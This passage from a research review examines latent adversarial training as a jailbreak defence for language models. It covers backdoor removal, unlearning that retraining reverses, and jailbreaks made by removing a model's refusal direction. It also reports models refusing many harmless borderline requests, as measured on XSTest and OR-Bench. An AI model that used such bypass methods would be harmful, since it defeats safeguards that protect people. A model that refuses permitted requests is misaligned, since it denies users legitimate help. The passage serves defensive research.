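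Most of this evidence concerns small models. All the models Sheshadri and colleagues used had fewer than ten billion parameters. The largest model trained with LAT in *MIXAT* is Qwen2.5-14B. The attacks succeeded on 75% of requests to this model, compared with 92.5% for the EAT version and 15% for the MIXAT version. *MIXAT* also applies EAT and MIXAT, but not LAT, to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

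### Does the training remove the harmful ability?

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that LAT can remove the circuitry behind harmful behaviour, and they consider their results to support this without confirming it. Jailbreak scores cannot show whether a model has lost an ability or very reliably refuses to use it, because it would give the same answers in both cases.

Their best evidence comes from backdoors. They took five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, and tried to remove the harmful behaviour without using the triggers. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. On prompts with the trigger, the average score was −9.3 originally, −6.3 after DPO and 1.9 after DPO with targeted LAT. So LAT greatly weakened a behaviour that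 the training prompts never set off. Some of the behaviour remained, since the same models averaged about 3.9 on prompts without the trigger.

The unlearning experiments are less encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make Zephyr-7B forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, using two existing methods with and without LAT. One method, RMU, trains the model to produce meaningless activations when it reads text on the hazardous subject. RMU with LAT reduced the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test from 62.5% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing.

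They then trained the model again on just two examples from the hazardous material, repeating them up to 20 times, and the score recovered to 43.0%. Two examples can hardly teach a model that much biology, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. LAT did make it harder to recover. Averaged over both methods and both subjects, the retraining closed 59.9% of the gap to the original model with LAT and 74.7% without it.

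Unlearning is a different task from refusing, and Sheshadri and colleagues do not report the same retraining test for their jailbreak defence. The most direct evidence that this defence did not erase the model's ability to give harmful answers comes from Yu and colleagues, who could still jailbreak the released Llama-3 model nearly half the time by removing its refusal feature.

LAT also seems to change how models represent refusal. In Llama-2, untargeted LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions of the activation space than ordinary safety fine-tuning or embedding perturbations did. Removing a refusal direction from the activations was also a more effective attack when that direction was computed from the LAT model. Targeted LAT may behave differently, but these results are what one would expect if the training mainly strengthens refusal and leaves the model's ability to answer harmful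 requests in place. An attacker needs access to a model's internals to exploit this weakness, so it matters most for models whose weights anyone can download.

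## What the method costs in compute and usefulness

RT-EAT-LAT takes far less computation than R2D2. Its main drawback is that the trained model refuses many more harmless requests that look harmful.

### Computer time and money

Sheshadri and colleagues measured compute by counting forward and backward passes through the model. A forward pass computes an output, and a backward pass computes gradients, which measure how the loss would change with each number the optimiser can adjust. RT-EAT and RT-EAT-LAT each use 9 times as much compute as refusal training. R2D2 uses 6,558 times as much as refusal training, or about 729 times as much as RT-EAT-LAT. Attacking the hidden layers as well as the embeddings adds no passes, because one backward pass gives the gradients for all of them.

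The saving in GPU-hours (the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they run) was only about 36-fold. The pass count does not account for R2D2's ability to run many passes in parallel. The candidate prompts in each round of a GCG search do not depend on one another, so a GPU can process many in one batch. The steps of a latent attack have to run in sequence, since each one starts from the previous step's perturbation. In addition, most of R2D2's passes are forward passes, which need about half as much arithmetic as backward ones.

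The 36-fold difference in GPU-hours is the relevant figure for a budget, because GPU rental is charged by the GPU-hour. R2D2 ran on eight GPUs and the other methods on one, so if the GPUs were of the same type, R2D2 took only about four and a half times as long in wall-clock time. The pass count is more useful for comparing algorithms independently of the hardware. It may also be a better guide for very large models, where fewer candidates fit in memory at once and batching helps less.

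The pass count also depends on the settings. Xhonneux and colleagues counted in the same way and found that R2D2 needed 299 times as many passes as embedding-space training, while the figures from Sheshadri and colleagues imply a ratio of 729 for RT-EAT. Nearly all of R2D2's computation goes into searching for adversarial prompts. In the runs that *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes, updating the weights took less than 3% of the computation.

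*MIXAT* gives estimates in dollars. The R2D2 figures come from Mazeika and colleagues.

| Model | Training | GPUs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 8 A100s | 16 h | $192.00 |
| Zephyr-7B | EAT | 2 A100s | 6 h 40 min | $20.00 |
| Zephyr-7B | LAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | $8.30 |
| Zephyr-7B | MIXAT | 1 H200 | 2 h 5 min | $10.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | EAT | 3 A100s | 7 h 10 min | $32.30 |
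| Llama-3-8B | LAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 25 min | $7.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | MIXAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | $8.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | EAT | 2 H200s | 5 h 40 min | $56.70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | LAT | 1 H200 | 2 h 15 min | $11.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MIXAT | 2 H200s | 3 h | $30.20 |

On Zephyr, R2D2 cost about 23 times as much as LAT and used about 77 times as many GPU-hours. The cost gap is smaller because LAT ran on H200s, which cost more than three times as much per hour as the A100s used for R2D2. LAT's cost advantage over newer methods is small. It saved one or two dollars compared with MIXAT on the two smaller models, and it needed more memory (72 GB against 52 GB on Zephyr). The saving was larger on Qwen2.5-14B, where MIXAT used two GPUs. LAT was also cheaper than EAT, probably in large part because the LAT runs had 100 steps and the EAT runs had 760.

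At these prices, testing a model can cost more than training it. *MIXAT* estimates that running GCG on 240 HarmBench requests would take six days per model on one A100, or about $216 at the A100 price in the table. Developers who use LAT also have to try several perturbation sizes and test the resulting models, so producing a good model costs more than a single training run.

Chen and colleagues timed only the construction of perturbations. Targeted LAT took 0.85 seconds per perturbation, ReFAT took 0.24 seconds, and their own target-free method took 0.012 seconds. But the target-free method makes 64 perturbations at once, so a full set takes about 0.77 seconds, nearly as long as a single targeted perturbation. It also needs roughly 64 times as much memory for activations during that step.

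### General ability

Sheshadri and colleagues used three measures of usefulness. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to open-ended questions, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The compliance rate is the share of harmless requests that the model does not refuse.

On Llama-3, RT-EAT-LAT lowered all three:

| Llama-3-8B | MMLU | MT-Bench | Compliance |
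|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.638 | 0.839 | 1.000 |
| RT | 0.639 | 0.836 | 1.000 |
| RT-EAT-LAT | 0.613 | 0.829 | 0.998 |

Plain refusal training did better on every measure, although the differences on MT-Bench are within the margin of error. The loss on MMLU is small but looks real. *MIXAT* also found a drop in the released Llama-3 model, from 60.8% to 58.3%.

On Llama-2, RT-EAT-LAT beat R2D2 and RT-EAT on MMLU and compliance. Its MT-Bench score was 0.586, compared with 0.569 for R2D2, 0.622 for RT-EAT and 0.633 for the original model. The lead over R2D2 is too small to mean much. The gap to RT-EAT is well outside the margin of error, so adding the latent perturbations seems to have made the model's answers worse. Llama-3's MT-Bench score may have held up better because its runs used the KL penalty instead of ordinary fine-tuning.

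The other uses of LAT also lowered MMLU scores only slightly. When Sheshadri and colleagues removed backdoors without any clues about the triggers, adding LAT to DPO lowered the score by less than one point. Adding it to the unlearning method RMU lowered the score by 1.2 points.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

The compliance figure of 0.998 probably makes the method look better than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and the original Llama-3 complied with all of them. Such an easy test is unlikely to detect over-refusal, which mostly affects requests near the boundary between harmless and harmful.

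They also counted refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, which misses unusually worded refusals and counts garbled text as compliance. This is probably the smaller problem, because *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment by Cao and others in which phrase matching came close to how three human annotators judged answers to borderline harmless requests.

XSTest is a harder test, with 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. *MIXAT* reports that the original Llama-3 complied with 98.0% of them and the released LAT model with 63.6%, so refusals rose from 5 to 91. The same LAT model complied with all 40 of the simpler harmless requests that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote, so the easy test again showed no problem.

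| Model and training | MMLU | ARC-Easy | MT-Bench | Simple requests | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, original | 60.8 | 79.1 | 73.3 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3, EAT | 58.0 | 79.7 | 65.7 | 65.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3, LAT, released model | 58.3 | 73.1 | 67.3 | 100.0 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3, LAT, retrained | 55.9 | 57.9 | 72.2 | 97.5 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3, MIXAT | 59.1 | 80.4 | 55.6 | 85.0 | 40.0 |
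| Zephyr-7B, original | 56.2 | 81.0 | 61.4 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 56.1 | 80.1 | 50.2 | 30.0 | 33.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, LAT with KL penalty | 55.4 | 50.3 | 62.1 | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, LAT with fine-tuning | 22.9 | 31.7 | 54.4 | 45.0 | 38.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, MIXAT | 55.8 | 81.4 | 54.3 | 97.5 | 74.0 |

All figures are percentages. The last two columns give compliance rates, and ARC-Easy is a multiple-choice test of school science.

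LAT's competitors often did worse on XSTest. The Llama-3 model trained with MIXAT, which resisted jailbreaks better than the released LAT model, complied with only 40.0% of the requests and had a much lower MT-Bench score, but it kept its ability on ARC-Easy, while the LAT model lost six points. XSTest results vary a lot by chance. Three Zephyr models trained with MIXAT, differing only in the random seed, complied with 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the requests, so a gap of twenty points between two single runs may be due to chance.

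Plain refusal training can also cause over-refusal. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) report that this training lowered Llama-2's compliance on XSTest from 72.0% to 30.0%. On ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, compliance fell only from 99.3% to 96.6%.

### The trade-off when others retrain the model

Of the two LAT versions of Llama-3, the released model was harder to jailbreak, while the copy that MIXAT's developers trained refused fewer borderline requests, which suggests a trade-off. The copy was also much worse at multiple-choice questions. Its ARC-Easy score was 57.9%, about 21 points below the original model's.

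On Zephyr the trade-off was steeper, and any gain in robustness noticeably reduced compliance and test scores. With ordinary fine-tuning as the benign term, the model's MMLU score fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The model also refused more than half of the simple harmless requests. With the KL penalty, it kept its MMLU score and complied with most harmless requests, but it lost about 31 points on ARC-Easy and was almost as easy to jailbreak as before.

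The model may have kept some of its knowledge despite its score of 22.9%. Its MT-Bench score was 54.4%, about the same as the MIXAT model's, which a model that knew nothing could hardly have achieved. *MIXAT* ran the multiple-choice tests without the chat template, the formatting that normally marks the user's and the model's turns. The training may have damaged the model's ability to pick an answer in that format more than it damaged the underlying knowledge, but few developers would accept the model in either case.

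R2D2 also made Zephyr refuse too often. The model complied with only 30.0% of the simple harmless requests but kept the original Zephyr's MMLU score, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the problem.

### Reducing over-refusal

One remedy is to correct the model's activations while it is in use. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* presents LATPC, a method that does this after adversarial training similar to ReFAT. The training removes the refusal feature only in the activation dimensions where harmful and harmless requests differ most consistently.

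The paper also offers an explanation for over-refusal. Before adversarial training, the activations for harmless requests that look harmful lie close to those for ordinary harmless requests. Afterwards, they lie between the harmless and the harmful groups, and the model is more likely to refuse them. The calibration is meant to move them back:

1. For each layer, the developers train a linear classifier to distinguish harmless requests that look harmful from ordinary harmless ones. It computes a score, W·h + b, from the activations h, and the sigmoid function turns this score into a probability.
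2. When a user sends a request, the classifier estimates the probability that it belongs to the harmful-looking group.
3. If the probability exceeds a threshold close to zero, the method shifts h along the direction of W, by just enough to bring the probability down to the threshold.

In an invented example, the score is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73, and the threshold is a probability of 0.01, which corresponds to a score of about −4.6. The score has to fall by about 5.6, so if W has length 2, the activations must move 2.8 units in the direction opposite to W. The model's weights do not change, and the extra computation is negligible.

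On 130 harmless but borderline requests from the OR-Bench benchmark, the original Llama-3 refused 10.0%, the targeted LAT model 44.6% and the LATPC model 26.2%. In a separate comparison in the same paper, LATPC's refusal rate was 36.2% with calibration and 52.3% without it. The paper does not explain why the full method's rate was 26.2% in one comparison and 36.2% in the other. Calibration reduced refusals, but even the lower rate for the full method is more than twice the original model's.

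Calibration can also weaken the defence. On Mistral-7B, it cut refusals of borderline requests from 83.1% to 45.0%, but raised the success rate of one strong attack from 10.7% to 26.4%. This is probably because the classifier is trained only on harmless requests. It has not learned to leave harmful ones alone, so it may push a disguised harmful request towards the harmless group and make the model more willing to answer. On Llama-3, however, calibration cut the same attack's success rate from 67.9% to 13.8%, which this explanation would not predict. The experiments do not apply calibration to a targeted LAT model, so it is unclear how much it would help there.

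Changing the training may work better. Chen and colleagues also used OR-Bench, and their results for targeted LAT on Llama-3 are close to those in the LATPC paper:

| Refusals on OR-Bench (%) | Original | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.97 | 38.44 | 29.87 | 19.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.58 | 21.51 | 16.72 | 12.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 4.67 | 3.63 | 4.15 |

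Targeted LAT roughly quadrupled refusals on all three models. On Llama-3, the target-free method led to about half as many refusals as targeted LAT, but the difference was smaller on Mistral. The target-free method also preserved slightly more general ability. Llama-3's average score across several standard tests was 63.9% originally, 61.9% after targeted LAT and 63.1% after target-free training.

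The training data may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues included 1,000 harmless requests from OR-Bench in their training data, which were separate from the test requests but of the same kind. Coalson and Hong likewise added 200 XSTest requests to their training data and call this "critical" for preventing indiscriminate refusals. Sheshadri and colleagues used only ordinary conversations from UltraChat to preserve usefulness, and adding borderline requests would be an easy change to their method.

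Refusal rates from different papers are not always comparable, even on the same benchmark. The LATPC paper reports that the original Mistral-7B refused 22.5% of OR-Bench requests, while Chen and colleagues report 1.21% for the same version of the model. The LATPC figures include indirect refusals and cover only 130 requests, which may explain some of the gap. Comparisons between methods within one paper are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates.
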